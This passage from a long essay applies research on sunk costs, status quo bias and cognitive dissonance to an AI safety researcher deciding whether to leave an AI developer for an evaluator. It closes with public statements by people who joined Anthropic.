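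If the same fraction applied to Joan, starting at 80% capability work instead of 40% would raise the share she thought best by about 10 percentage points. There is no particular reason to expect the same fraction, and the students may have had good reasons to consider the last allocation. The previous commissioner presumably knew something about the district, and the town and the farms may have planned around what he gave them. Joan can ask whether similar reasons support her 60%. If her manager chose that figure on her first day to fill a staff shortage, it is very weak evidence of which share would be best now.

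## Sunk costs in an AI career

Joan may feel that leaving would waste the three years she has given the developer. Those years are over whichever job she takes, but her decision still affects some of what she gained from them.

According to standard economic doctrine, which Steele (1996) sets out, the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it, and only costs one can still avoid should affect a decision. So for each thing Joan has at stake, she can ask whether she would have more of it in one job than in the other.

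Neither staying nor leaving will change how many years she has worked there or how hard she worked. Her vested shares may be worth a great deal, but they make no difference to the choice if her contract lets her keep and sell them on the same terms either way. They can still affect her judgement. If half her savings are in the company, she has a financial reason to believe that its models are safe, and moving to the evaluator won't remove that reason unless she sells the shares.

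She can count her unvested shares, her access to unreleased models, her colleagues' trust and her influence over later decisions in her decision, because they all depend on her staying. She should value each by what it will do from now on. Her colleagues' trust took three years to earn, but it would be worth just as much if she had earned it in a week.

### Shares and pay

Shares are easy to miscount, because a company may pay for past work at a future date. Many companies have a *vesting cliff*, a minimum period that new employees must work before any of their shares vest. The industry standard is 12 months. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing the cliff, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar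 change in the summer of 2025. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares.

Suppose a company grants a new employee 48 blocks of shares, one for each month of the next four years. With a six-month cliff, she owns nothing after five months, and working one more month brings her six blocks. Without the cliff, she already owns five blocks, and one more month brings her only the sixth. Her five months of work are in the past in both cases, but with the cliff, the shares for them are still to come, so she has a sensible financial reason to wait a month. Joan passed any cliff long ago and should count only the shares that would vest from now on.

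In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described "enormous pay" for elite AI researchers, some of whom want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Some also fear that they will lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. If Joan shares this fear, she has a reason to prefer the job that pays more in the next few years. A listing might make her vested shares easier to sell, but she doesn't have to stay to benefit if former employees can sell on the same terms.

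Top researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power and about influence over what their companies build. Long service evidently doesn't keep all of them from leaving. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded another AI company, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. These are some of the most sought-after people in the field, so Joan may find it harder than they did to move and to return.

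### How strongly past spending holds people

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect with real money at a university theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket either the normal price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

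This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and Arkes and Blumer found no significant effect of price across the whole season. The difference in the first half was significant only on a test that looked for an effect in the direction they had predicted. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one, which is odd.

The question about the two ski trips is weaker evidence than it looks. In another version, students had won a free trip and could choose between Michigan, worth $100, and Wisconsin, worth $50, which they expected to enjoy more. They had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain why 44 of the 86 chose Michigan, about the same proportion as in the version where students had paid for both trips. Perhaps the higher price made them doubt that Wisconsin would be better.

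The largest effect came from a story about an airline company. Students imagined that they were its president and had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the research money to finish. In another version, the company had not yet begun, and an employee suggested spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students would spend the money.

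The students who had already started may have had a better reason to continue than those figures suggest, because another $1 million would buy them a $10 million plane. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and ran another version in which the company would begin a $10 million plane. Again only 10 of 60 agreed, but they would have had to spend the whole $10 million. Neither comparison group was offered the same plane for the same further spending as the students who had already started. If Joan has nearly finished a safety project, she can count the short time left, say two months, as a reason to continue, but not the years she has already put into it.

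Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among students told their company had already spent the money and 34 among the others. The stories have the same flaw as before, so some of the difference may be reasonable. But if past spending does make people more optimistic, Joan might overestimate what she will achieve by staying even if she ignores her three years when she decides.

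### Cadets and the draft lottery

A study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, published in 1974, gives better evidence about people who belong to an organisation. Its working paper, *The Attitudinal and Behavioral Consequences of Changing a Major Organizational Reward* (Staw, 1973), covers 550 students who were in the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC) during the Vietnam War. The ROTC trains American university students to become army officers. Many of the 550 had joined partly to avoid the draft, and the students rated this highest of eight reasons for joining.

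In December 1969 and July 1970, the government held lotteries that gave each young man a number based on his date of birth. Men with numbers from 1 to 122 were most likely to face the draft, and those with numbers 245 or higher were least likely. So a cadet with a high number had, by luck, lost his main reason for being in ROTC.

Some cadets had not yet signed a contract and could leave. Among them, 34.4% of those with low numbers left, compared with 43.7% of those with middle numbers and 62.6% of those with high numbers. We would expect this pattern if people weigh what an organisation offers them and leave when it offers less.

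Other cadets had signed their contracts before they learned their lottery numbers. The contract required them to stay in ROTC for the rest of their studies and then to serve as officers if the army wanted them. At three of the four campuses, a cadet's lottery number made no difference to whether he left. On a five-point scale of satisfaction with ROTC, cadets with low numbers averaged 2.85, those in the middle 3.11, and those with high numbers, who least needed the programme, 3.47. The cadets with high numbers also did better in their ROTC courses in the term of the first lottery and in the next one, though not significantly better in the two after that.

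Staw explains this with Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict. A cadet with a high number had committed himself to years of drills and military service that he could have avoided. He couldn't undo the contract, but he could become more comfortable with it by deciding that ROTC was worthwhile.

Staw found no effect on the cadets' grades outside ROTC, where one would expect men with high numbers to do better too if they were simply in a better mood. The small sample is a bigger worry. The satisfaction figures come from 74 cadets, 26 of whom had high numbers. Staw also excluded the cadets who had signed at the Urbana campus, because more of those with high numbers had managed to leave, which suggests that the contract didn't really hold them there. Excluding them was sensible, but he decided to do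 it after seeing who had left.

We also can't compare how satisfied the bound and free cadets were. Staw didn't report attitudes among the free cadets because many of the unhappy ones had already left, which would have made the average misleading. The lottery numbers were random, but who signed a contract was not, since only cadets admitted to the advanced programme did so. Luck in the lottery made free cadets more likely to leave and bound cadets more satisfied, but we don't know whether signing a contract would have had the same effect on the cadets who never signed one.

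### Joining and staying after the lottery

Every free cadet with a high lottery number faced something like the join-today question. He had learned something important since joining, and had to decide whether ROTC was still worth his time.

Staw's data also include people who actually decided whether to join. Of 80 cadets who joined after learning their numbers, 51 had low numbers and only 4 had high ones. About as many men in the population would have had high numbers as low ones, so men with high numbers were roughly one-thirteenth as likely to join. Existing members who were free to leave reacted much less strongly. About 37% of those with high numbers stayed, compared with 66% of those with low numbers, so they were a little more than half as likely to stay.

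Sunk costs may explain some of this large gap between joining and staying. But the existing members had chosen ROTC before the lottery, so they probably liked military life more than young men in general did. Some may also have made friends there or got used to the drills. A cadet could reasonably stay in a programme he wouldn't join now, for the same reasons that Joan could stay in a job she wouldn't take today.

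The join-today question leaves out the years Joan has already worked, so it works well if she dislikes the job, thinks it does little good, and stays only because leaving would make those three years seem pointless. She will probably say no, and will then need a reason for staying that concerns the future.

The question may not help if those years have changed her opinion of the company. A cadet with a high number who had signed a contract might well have said, sincerely, that he would join again. Arkes and Blumer distinguish sunk-cost effects from dissonance partly on the ground that people who keep putting money into a failing investment don't usually come to enjoy it. A person who knows that she dislikes her job can notice that something else is keeping her there, but if she has talked herself into liking it, she may find nothing wrong.

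Staw (1976) predicts that people will justify their earlier behaviour by taking too favourable a view of its results. Arkes and Blumer report that, in his study, business students who felt responsible for a decision invested more in it when it had lost money than when it had gone well. Joan might face a similar situation with a safety team that she persuaded the company to set up. If the company ignores the team, she could be slower than others to notice.

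Joan hasn't signed a contract like the cadets', and can resign whenever she likes. Dissonance should affect her less if she feels free to go, and more if her mortgage depends on her next block of shares or if she has publicly defended the company. She can check when her opinion of the company improved. If it improved after the company delayed a release because of a failed safety test, she had a good reason, but she should be suspicious of the change if it came just after she turned down another job and she had learned nothing new.

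### Redeeming past work

To honour sunk costs is to let past spending count in favour of carrying on, and some philosophers deny that this is always a mistake. The best-known defence is Thomas Kelly's, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Kelly thinks that although we can't change what happened, we can sometimes affect whether it was in vain.

Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes Kelly on people who made sacrifices for a valuable project and can no longer finish it. Somebody else may be able to finish it for them, which Kelly calls *redeeming* their efforts. Suppose a colleague of Joan's spent two years on a way to detect when a model is lying, then became too ill to work, and Joan could complete it. She may want his two years to lead to something, and that is a reasonable thing to want, because whether they do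 depends on what she does next.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson finds the idea interesting. Kelly often writes of "sacrifices", but Weatherson suspects that more needs saying about what makes a past action worth redeeming. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), he recalls that the Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark, who had a $5 million salary, long after he had stopped hitting well. Nobody should want to redeem that salary by sending him out to bat again. The ill colleague's two years seem more worth redeeming than Joan's three, since the company paid her well and she mostly enjoyed them.

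People may also want to redeem their past for the sake of their life as a whole. Callahan (2013), in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, describes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A couple who have spent their lives building up a family restaurant refuse a large chain's offer to buy it, because selling would make their life story one of successful sell-outs. They might be better off with the money in most other ways, but they care about what their years of work amounted to.

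In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen accepts that it is irrational to care about a true sunk cost, but argues that a past investment isn't one if we can still change its significance, which is roughly what it contributes to our excellence as people who pursue goals over time. On this view, the couple are still deciding what kind of story those years will belong to, rather than trying to recover their investment.

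A more ordinary defence is that someone who finishes what she starts earns a reputation for reliability. Robert Nozick added that a person who knows she will follow through on her commitments takes more care in making them. These benefits come later, so Joan can count them without giving weight to the past for its own sake.

### Hiding a bad bet

Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, offers a less noble reason. If you paid $100 for an opera ticket but would rather stay at home on the night, you feel that you ought to go because you paid for it. You would stay at home without hesitation if you had found the ticket in the street. But if you rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the sun shone all weekend, you feel no pressure to wear it, although that money is gone too.

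Doody explains the difference with *diachronic misfortune*, which you suffer when your choices over time lead to a result you think is worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. If you stay at home, everyone can see that you would have done better not to buy the ticket. If you go, people may believe you wanted to see the opera all along. Nobody would believe a similar story if you wore a raincoat in the sunshine. In his view, people honour sunk costs when doing so lets them tell a flattering and believable story about themselves. He cites four studies in which the sunk cost effect shrank once it was clear that carrying on was worse than never having started, though he calls this evidence scant.

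He thinks it is reasonable to want to tell such a story, because we rely on other people to cooperate with us, and they prefer teammates who don't seem fickle or prone to bad bets. Acting on that desire needn't be irrational as long as other considerations don't outweigh it. One of his examples is a person who has spent years working her way up in finance and is no longer sure that she enjoys it.

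Joan could have the same motive. If she resigns because she thinks the work is dangerous, people may ask why she took the job. But she can believably say that she joined to make the models safer, learned a great deal and left when she could do more elsewhere. Many people would admire that more than staying. So Doody's argument doesn't clearly favour either job. He also points out that a person can suffer diachronic misfortune after choosing rationally at every stage, so Joan has less to hide than she might think. If she stays to protect her reputation for good judgement, she may mislead colleagues who treat her presence as a sign that the company is safe.

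### When other people bear the risk

The opera-goer and the restaurant owners bear the losses from preserving their own life stories. If the opera is dull, the ticket-holder loses an evening, and the couple give up money they were entitled to refuse. But suppose the restaurant's old kitchen regularly gave customers food poisoning and the chain would replace it. The couple's wish not to be sell-outs would then be a very poor reason to keep the place as it was, because the customers haven't agreed to fall ill for the sake of somebody else's life story. If Joan's work does put people in danger, she is in much the same position.

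Kelly's argument can concern other people's sacrifices, which might make it seem stronger than Doody's here. 80,000 Hours' *Good generals let their soldiers die in vain* (2012) warns that generals have fought on in hopeless battles because they could not bear their soldiers to have died for nothing, and have led many more men to their deaths. Wanting to redeem the dead is understandable, but it can't justify more deaths without a good chance of success.

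Harm already done to others raises a further problem. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what we should do if pursuing a worthwhile goal has already caused as much harm as the goal seemed to justify, and we still haven't achieved it. In his example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. If you pull a lever, there is an even chance that the trolley will stop safely. Otherwise it will kill one person on a side track and come round again towards the five, with somebody else now on the side track. Suppose that saving five lives justifies at most one expected death. If you pull the lever and somebody dies, should you pull it again?

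On the *Prospective View*, you should consider only what can still happen. The odds are the same as before, so you should pull it again, and keep pulling it however many people have died. On the *Quota View*, the first death used up all the harm that saving the five could justify, so you must stop, even if the person now on the side track risks losing only a finger. Lazar thinks both views go wrong in some cases. He defends a *Discount View*, on which your reasons to pursue the goal weaken as the harm mounts, but never fall below a certain level. You could still risk a finger to save five people, but you couldn't go on risking lives at the same odds forever.

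Suppose Joan decided three years ago that getting the company to adopt her safety method was worth helping to bring dangerous models forward by up to six months. She has now brought them forward by six months, and the company hasn't adopted the method. Her manager says the company will adopt it if she helps with another project, which would bring dangerous models forward by another six months. On the Quota View, she should refuse. On the Prospective View, she may accept if the bargain is still a good one, though she should treat three years without success as evidence that it isn't. On the Discount View, she needs better terms than she would have accepted at the start. On none of these views is the harm she has already done a reason to continue.

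Lazar mentions another possible view, that earlier sacrifices make it more urgent to reach the goal, but he sets it aside. This view would be the closest to Kelly's idea, but it awkwardly implies that the more harm Joan had already done without success, the more further harm she could justify.

The desire to redeem past work can reasonably break a tie. If moving and staying would be equally good for everyone else, Joan may stay to finish her colleague's project. That desire should count for very little against a real increase in danger to other people.

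The desire to redeem past sacrifices may not even favour staying. Doody quotes Kelly as describing a desire that past sacrifices contribute to the same valuable result for which people made them. Joan joined the developer to make AI safer. If her work there now makes it more dangerous, another three years will not redeem the first three. But if she moves to the evaluator, and it catches a dangerous model because she knows how developers train them, those first three years will have helped achieve what she wanted.

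Joan could avoid this conclusion by changing her mind about what the years were for. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Kelly cites, observed that people often adopt new goals that make their past efforts look useful. She might start to say that she has really been helping to cure diseases. That could be a good reason to build AI, but if she never mentioned it when she took the job, she should ask whether she believes it because of the evidence or because it would let her stay.

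## Whether asking the question corrects the bias

Joan can ask herself in a few seconds whether she would join today, but it is unclear whether asking makes her decision less biased. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the join-today question, or of the reversal test, on real career decisions. Levitt's coin toss did change what some people did about their jobs, but it did so by assigning them a choice.

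A useful trial would measure how much people's starting points affect their choices. Counting resignations wouldn't be enough. If employees who answered the question resigned more often than those who didn't, the question might have corrected a bias towards staying, or it might have talked people out of jobs that suited them. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question about two colleges, roughly four in five people kept whichever job they had been given. If asking "Would you join today?" removed the bias, people who started at different colleges should give much more similar answers.

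The closest evidence comes from studies of shares, pensions, bank loans and an imaginary machine. In some, the status quo was actually removed, while in others people only imagined it was gone, which is all Joan does when she asks the question.

### Selling the shares

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen. Economists call this the *disposition effect*. Someone who paid $50 for a share now worth $40 may keep it because selling would make the loss final, although what she paid doesn't affect its future price.

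Weber and Camerer produced the effect in a laboratory for *The disposition effect in securities trading* (1998). Participants traded six risky shares whose prices changed every period. The price history gave clues about which shares were good, so someone reasoning correctly would not have tended to sell the winners and keep the losers, but the participants did. In another version, the experimenters automatically sold everyone's shares after each period, and participants could buy back any they wanted. This greatly reduced the effect.

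Participants learned nothing new about the shares from the sale. It only changed the question from "Shall I sell this?" to "Shall I buy it?", which is the same change Joan makes when she asks whether she would join today. The result is encouraging for her, particularly because the participants had been making a mistake and the new question reduced it.

But the experimenters actually sold the shares. An investor who only imagines a sale still owns the share afterwards, and if she decides she wouldn't buy it, she still has to bring herself to sell it at a loss. For Joan, the equivalent of a real sale would be a developer ending everyone's contract each December and letting them all sign up again the next morning.

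In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2015), some investors could place a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls to a limit they have chosen, or a take-gain order, which does the same if the price rises to a chosen limit. These investors showed a significantly smaller disposition effect than investors without this option, because they sold more of their losing shares and about the same proportion of their winning ones.

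In a later version, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) emphasise the role of time-inconsistent behaviour, in which someone plans to do one thing and does another when the time comes. An investor may intend to sell if the price falls to $40 and then lose her nerve when it does, but a stop-loss order triggers the sale automatically. Joan's written red lines are more like an order she has filled in but never sent to her broker, because if the company crosses one, she still has to carry out the resignation herself.

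### Making people choose

Employers can also remove a default without taking anything away, by requiring employees to choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that did this almost by accident, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k), a retirement savings plan. The company then switched to a telephone system that new employees could call if and when they wanted to enrol.

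After three months, 69% of people who joined the company in the first seven months of 1997 had enrolled, compared with 41% of those who joined in the same months of 1998. The 1998 group took thirty months to reach 69%.

An employee who did nothing got the same result under both systems, because the company treated a missing form as a refusal. But it didn't publicise this, and only about 5% of employees failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues think that so many returned it because it came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and because the human resources department reminded people who forgot. The form didn't push everyone towards the same answer, since roughly a quarter of the employees must have used it to say no.

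The deadline also did not seem to make people careless. On average, those who had to choose at once picked savings rates similar to those the later group reached after thirty months. Their rates also varied slightly less than the later group's once Carroll and colleagues had allowed for salary, age, sex and marital status.

The company didn't assign people to the two systems at random, and it moved from paper to telephone at the same time, which may have had its own effect. It also made the plan more attractive by letting employees borrow from their savings and adding more investment funds. That should have raised enrolment in the second group, so the true effect of the form may be larger than 28 percentage points. Employees in the first group who missed the 30-day deadline expected to wait until January for another chance, which might have hurried some of them. But if that were the whole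 explanation, the second group would have caught up within a year.

The second group nearly caught up, narrowing the gap from 17 points after two years to 5 points after three and a half. The form therefore seems mainly to have made people decide sooner, and to have changed the eventual decision for only a few. The employees in the study were also new, so they had not spent years outside the plan or told their friends that staying out of it was right. The study is good evidence that a compulsory choice stops people from putting off a decision, but weak evidence that it makes them less attached to what they have.

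A form could save Joan a year or two of delay if she already suspects that she should leave and keeps postponing the decision. But if she has sincerely persuaded herself that the developer is the best place for her, she will tick the box for staying.

### New executives and old loans

A bank that has lent money to a struggling company can make a *provision*, setting money aside for the likely loss. If the company still can't pay, the bank can write the loan off and accept that the money is gone. An executive who approved the loan has an obvious motive to delay both.

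Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for this motive in nine years of data from 132 California banks. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. These provisions and write-offs did not predict which managers would leave, so the banks were probably not just replacing people whose loans had gone bad.

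A bank's troubles could still cause both the departures and the write-offs. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar reduces this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. The new chief executives also set aside more for future bad loans and cut lending.

The banks actually got the kind of newcomer Andrew Grove had to imagine when he asked what a new chief executive would do. A newcomer's reputation doesn't depend on the old loans, and he or she hasn't spent years hearing why the borrower will soon recover. We can't tell which of these differences matters more, because a change of executive changes both at once.

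It is also unclear whether the new executives judged the loans better. If a new chief executive reports large losses in her first year, people will blame her predecessor, and her own results will look better afterwards. Share prices fell after the changes Sarkar studied. Investors may have learned of problems the previous chief executive had hidden, or thought the new one was being too cautious.

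Joan can ask someone else to review her decision. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested a similar idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for having one person make the original decision and another decide whether to continue. Closer monitoring may also help. McNamara (2002) cites an experiment by Kirby and Davis in which more monitoring reduced people's commitment to a failing course of action.

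A reviewer needn't be a better judge than Joan, as long as he didn't recommend the job to her three years ago and won't have to explain her resignation to anyone.

### A short exercise in self-questioning

A recent experiment on business decisions is perhaps the closest to what Joan does when she questions herself. Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026), in *Breaking the Status-Quo*, recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 283, nearly half of whom had started a business. One group read about status quo bias and then answered five prompts about times when they had repeated an old choice without properly considering the alternatives. A second group did these tasks in the opposite order. A third group described sketches of everyday scenes.

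Everyone then made three imaginary business decisions, each with one option that kept things as they were. People who had described the sketches chose that option an average of 0.90 times out of three. The average was 0.56 for those who had read about the bias first and 0.70 for those who had reflected first, which took less than five minutes. Reading about the bias therefore cut status quo choices from 30% to about 19%.

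The result for the second group is weak. Bastian and colleagues tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted, and the result was barely significant. It would not have been significant on the more usual test, which allows for a change in either direction. The results of the two exercises also did not differ significantly. No group did only the reading or only the reflection, so we can't tell whether both are necessary, although Bastian and colleagues say that just telling people about a bias often fails to change their decisions.

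People who have just read a description of status quo bias can probably guess what the experimenters hope to see, and they may avoid the status quo option for that reason. Choosing it less often also doesn't necessarily mean choosing better. Joan could read about the bias, become suspicious of every reason for staying and resign from a job she should have kept.

The decisions were also imaginary, so nobody had to give up shares or coworkers by choosing differently. Bastian and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts. Joan might need it to last for months, because she could decide that she wouldn't join today and still be working there months later.

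### Leaving an imaginary machine

Philosophers have tried a reversed question on a much stranger choice than Joan's. Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life. You would float in a tank while believing you were writing a great novel or making friends. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers conclude that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

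According to the EA Forum's entry on the reversal test, Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested also asking whether we would unplug from the experience machine if we were already connected. They speculated that most people would refuse to unplug. If so, people may reject the machine partly because they are not in it now.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, because of a mistake, and could now go back to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, about half chose to stay.

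Dan Weijers asked Nozick's original question in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), and 84% of his participants refused to plug in. So about 16% chose the machine when they imagined starting outside it, compared with 46% of De Brigard's students who imagined starting inside. The studies used different participants and differently worded questions, so the comparison is rough, but 30 percentage points is a large difference.

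The EA Forum's entry concludes that these experiments have on the whole vindicated Kolber and Greene. This slightly overstates the results, because 54% of De Brigard's students would have left the machine without knowing anything about the life outside. If people cared only about keeping the life they were used to, nearly all the students would have stayed. Many people apparently want to live in the real world, though not as many as Nozick's version of the question suggests.

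The reversed question also changes what people know about the alternative, not only where they start. Someone outside the machine compares her present life with one that the inventors promise will be wonderful, while a student who learns that he is already inside compares the only life he remembers with one he knows nothing about. He might stay because he is attached to his present life, or because he sensibly fears that the other one is terrible.

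Weijers criticizes the reversed scenarios more generally, arguing that they have their own status quo bias because they make the machine the familiar option. He therefore wrote a scenario in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one of them for good. He had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. When Weijers asked what would be best for the stranger, slightly more than half of the participants chose the machine. He concluded that people's answers to a reasonably unbiased scenario are not strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

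Some of the resistance to plugging in may also have nothing to do with the status quo. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), found people more willing to take a pill that gave them such experiences than to connect themselves to a machine. Both would be a change, so the difference must come from something else, such as a dislike of tanks and wires.

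These studies suggest that a reversed question is more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting it. If someone would neither enter the machine nor leave it, at least one of her answers probably depends on where she imagines starting, but she still wouldn't know which answer to trust. Similarly, Joan could discover that her answers about the two jobs conflict without finding out which job is better.

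Weijers's scenario resembles the question in which Joan is settled in two jobs and can keep only one, because the two options in each are equally familiar. Joan could also ask what would be best for somebody else in that position. Nobody seems to have tested whether either version of the question corrects the bias in career decisions.

### Opinions formed inside

When Joan imagines that she doesn't work at the developer, she still judges it by what she has come to believe in three years there. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the question can do much. A new bank executive looks at the old loans with a fresh mind, but Joan is only pretending to be new. Staw's cadets might have had the same difficulty, since some of them seem to have come to like a programme because they couldn't leave it.

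*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, by Samuel Hartzmark, Samuel Hirshman and Alex Imas (2021), shows one way that owning something can distort a person's opinion of it. The researchers gave people news about the quality of various goods, some of which the people owned. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. The non-owners' beliefs were close to what the news justified, so the owners were overreacting. The researchers found that people pay more attention to news about things they own, and therefore give too much weight to the most recent news.

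Suppose Joan, who works at an AI developer, and a friend outside the company both think there is a 20% chance that the company will one day release a model that has failed its safety tests. The company then delays a release because of a failed test. Suppose this justifies lowering the estimate to 15%. The friend does so, but Joan, who followed every meeting about the delay, lowers hers to 5%. She then imagines that she has never worked there and asks whether she would join. She still uses the 5% estimate to answer, and the question gives her no reason to change it.

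The same thing could happen in the other direction. If the company had released the model anyway, Joan might have raised her estimate far more than the news justified and resigned in the same week. Ownership doesn't simply make people think well of what they own, so we can't assume that someone inside a developer will be too favourable to it. (A job is not quite a possession, of course, and employees learn much that outsiders never hear. Joan may react more strongly than her friend because she understands the news better.)

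Hartzmark and colleagues also measured the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. The effect doubled after good news and disappeared after bad news. If the same is true of jobs, Joan's reluctance to leave may depend a great deal on whether the company's recent news has been good or bad.

Weber and Camerer's experiment gives some reason for hope, because changing the starting point seems to have helped people act on the beliefs they already had. But changing the starting point can't correct wrong beliefs. For that, Joan needs evidence that she didn't get from her colleagues, such as outside safety evaluations or the testimony of people who have left.

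She may also need to correct an imbalance in what she pays attention to. She has read every announcement her company has made for three years, but she knows the evaluator mainly through a few conversations. Before comparing the two jobs, she could spend a week reading the evaluator's reports and talking to its staff.

### Better ways to ask

A real change in Joan's circumstances should help more than an imagined one, though the evidence for this is indirect. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to compare their effect sizes.

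She could spend two months away from the office and the company's internal messages. The latest news would then influence her less, and she could find out whether she missed the work. But after an ordinary sabbatical, she will return to her job unless she acts to prevent it, so it would be better to agree with her manager that she will confirm her return in writing by a certain date. A longer break could create its own bias. After a year on secondment at the evaluator, she would be used to the job there and might be reluctant to leave it.

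Joan also has a real competing offer, which is much more useful than an imagined one. She can ask the evaluator about its projects and salary, and the job is hers if she accepts. But she can still avoid choosing, because if she lets the offer expire, she stays at the developer by default. She could write two short letters, one accepting the offer and one declining it, and send one by Friday. The letter declining the offer should explain why she is staying, so that she has to come up with reasons.

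An employee without an offer could set a date to review whether to stay. The pension study suggests that a deadline helps people who keep putting off a decision, but the company's deadline had two advantages over a note in a diary: the form came with others that people had to complete, and somebody noticed if it was missing. Joan could do her review in the same week as her tax return and ask a friend to ring her if she hasn't sent him the result.

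She should choose the date well in advance, so that a good or bad week doesn't prompt the review. It shouldn't fall just before some of her shares vest, because the easiest answer then will be to wait. If something alarming happens between reviews, she can bring the next one forward, but she should first check whether her friend finds the news as alarming as she does.

A developer could ask all its employees to make this choice once a year. Carroll and colleagues argue that compulsory decisions work best when people tend to procrastinate and the right choice varies widely between people. Both are probably true here, because the employees do different work, would have different alternatives and disagree about the danger. But compulsory choices force people to struggle with a question they may not know enough to answer, at a time that may not suit them. An engineer in her second month might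 have little idea what her work contributes to, and she could reasonably put the question off for a year.

The company would also have to decide who reads the answers. An employee who expects her manager to see the form has a strong reason to tick the box for staying, whatever she thinks. Someone outside the company could collect the forms and tell the company only whether each employee had returned one.

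## What current and former employees have said

Several people have publicly explained why they joined, stayed at or left an AI developer. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they agree about the danger more than one might expect.

### Joining with doubts

Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to join an AI developer, rather than whether to stay at one. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead the team studying how much was at stake in advanced AI. In late 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and published a long post about the move.

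In the post, he estimated at least a 10% chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that nobody has an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that its benefits don't currently justify the risk. He would support the right kind of global ban until people know much better how to build it safely.

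These views are consistent with his decision. A person can think that nobody should build a dangerous machine and still want a say in how it behaves if somebody is going to build it. Attachment to the status quo can't explain the move, because he left a job he was proud of. He must have judged that the future value of the new job outweighed the downsides of joining.

Carlsmith's judgement included some private benefits, so his yes is partly an answer to the personal question. When a reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, he replied that he might donate some of the money, but that he also cared about security, freedom and helping his family. Another reader put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith's role may be on a different pay scale. Like the signing bonus in Joan's sums, pay at that level can make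 someone join a company he would not have joined for its effect on the world alone.

The reader who asked about the shares was worried because someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe will lose money if he concludes that it isn't. An Anthropic employee answered that he held shares and had never noticed them affecting what he argued for at work. A third reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted this. He thought that his colleagues, his secure, high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him much more than the money did. If he is right, refusing the shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

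Carlsmith accepted that he had a conflict of interest. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and to give up his shares later if he came to think he should. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and a reader asked what conditions would require that. Somebody replied by quoting Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether other companies would follow or just laugh. An employee who adopts this as her red line will have to make a difficult political judgement to know whether the company has crossed it.

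### Leaving

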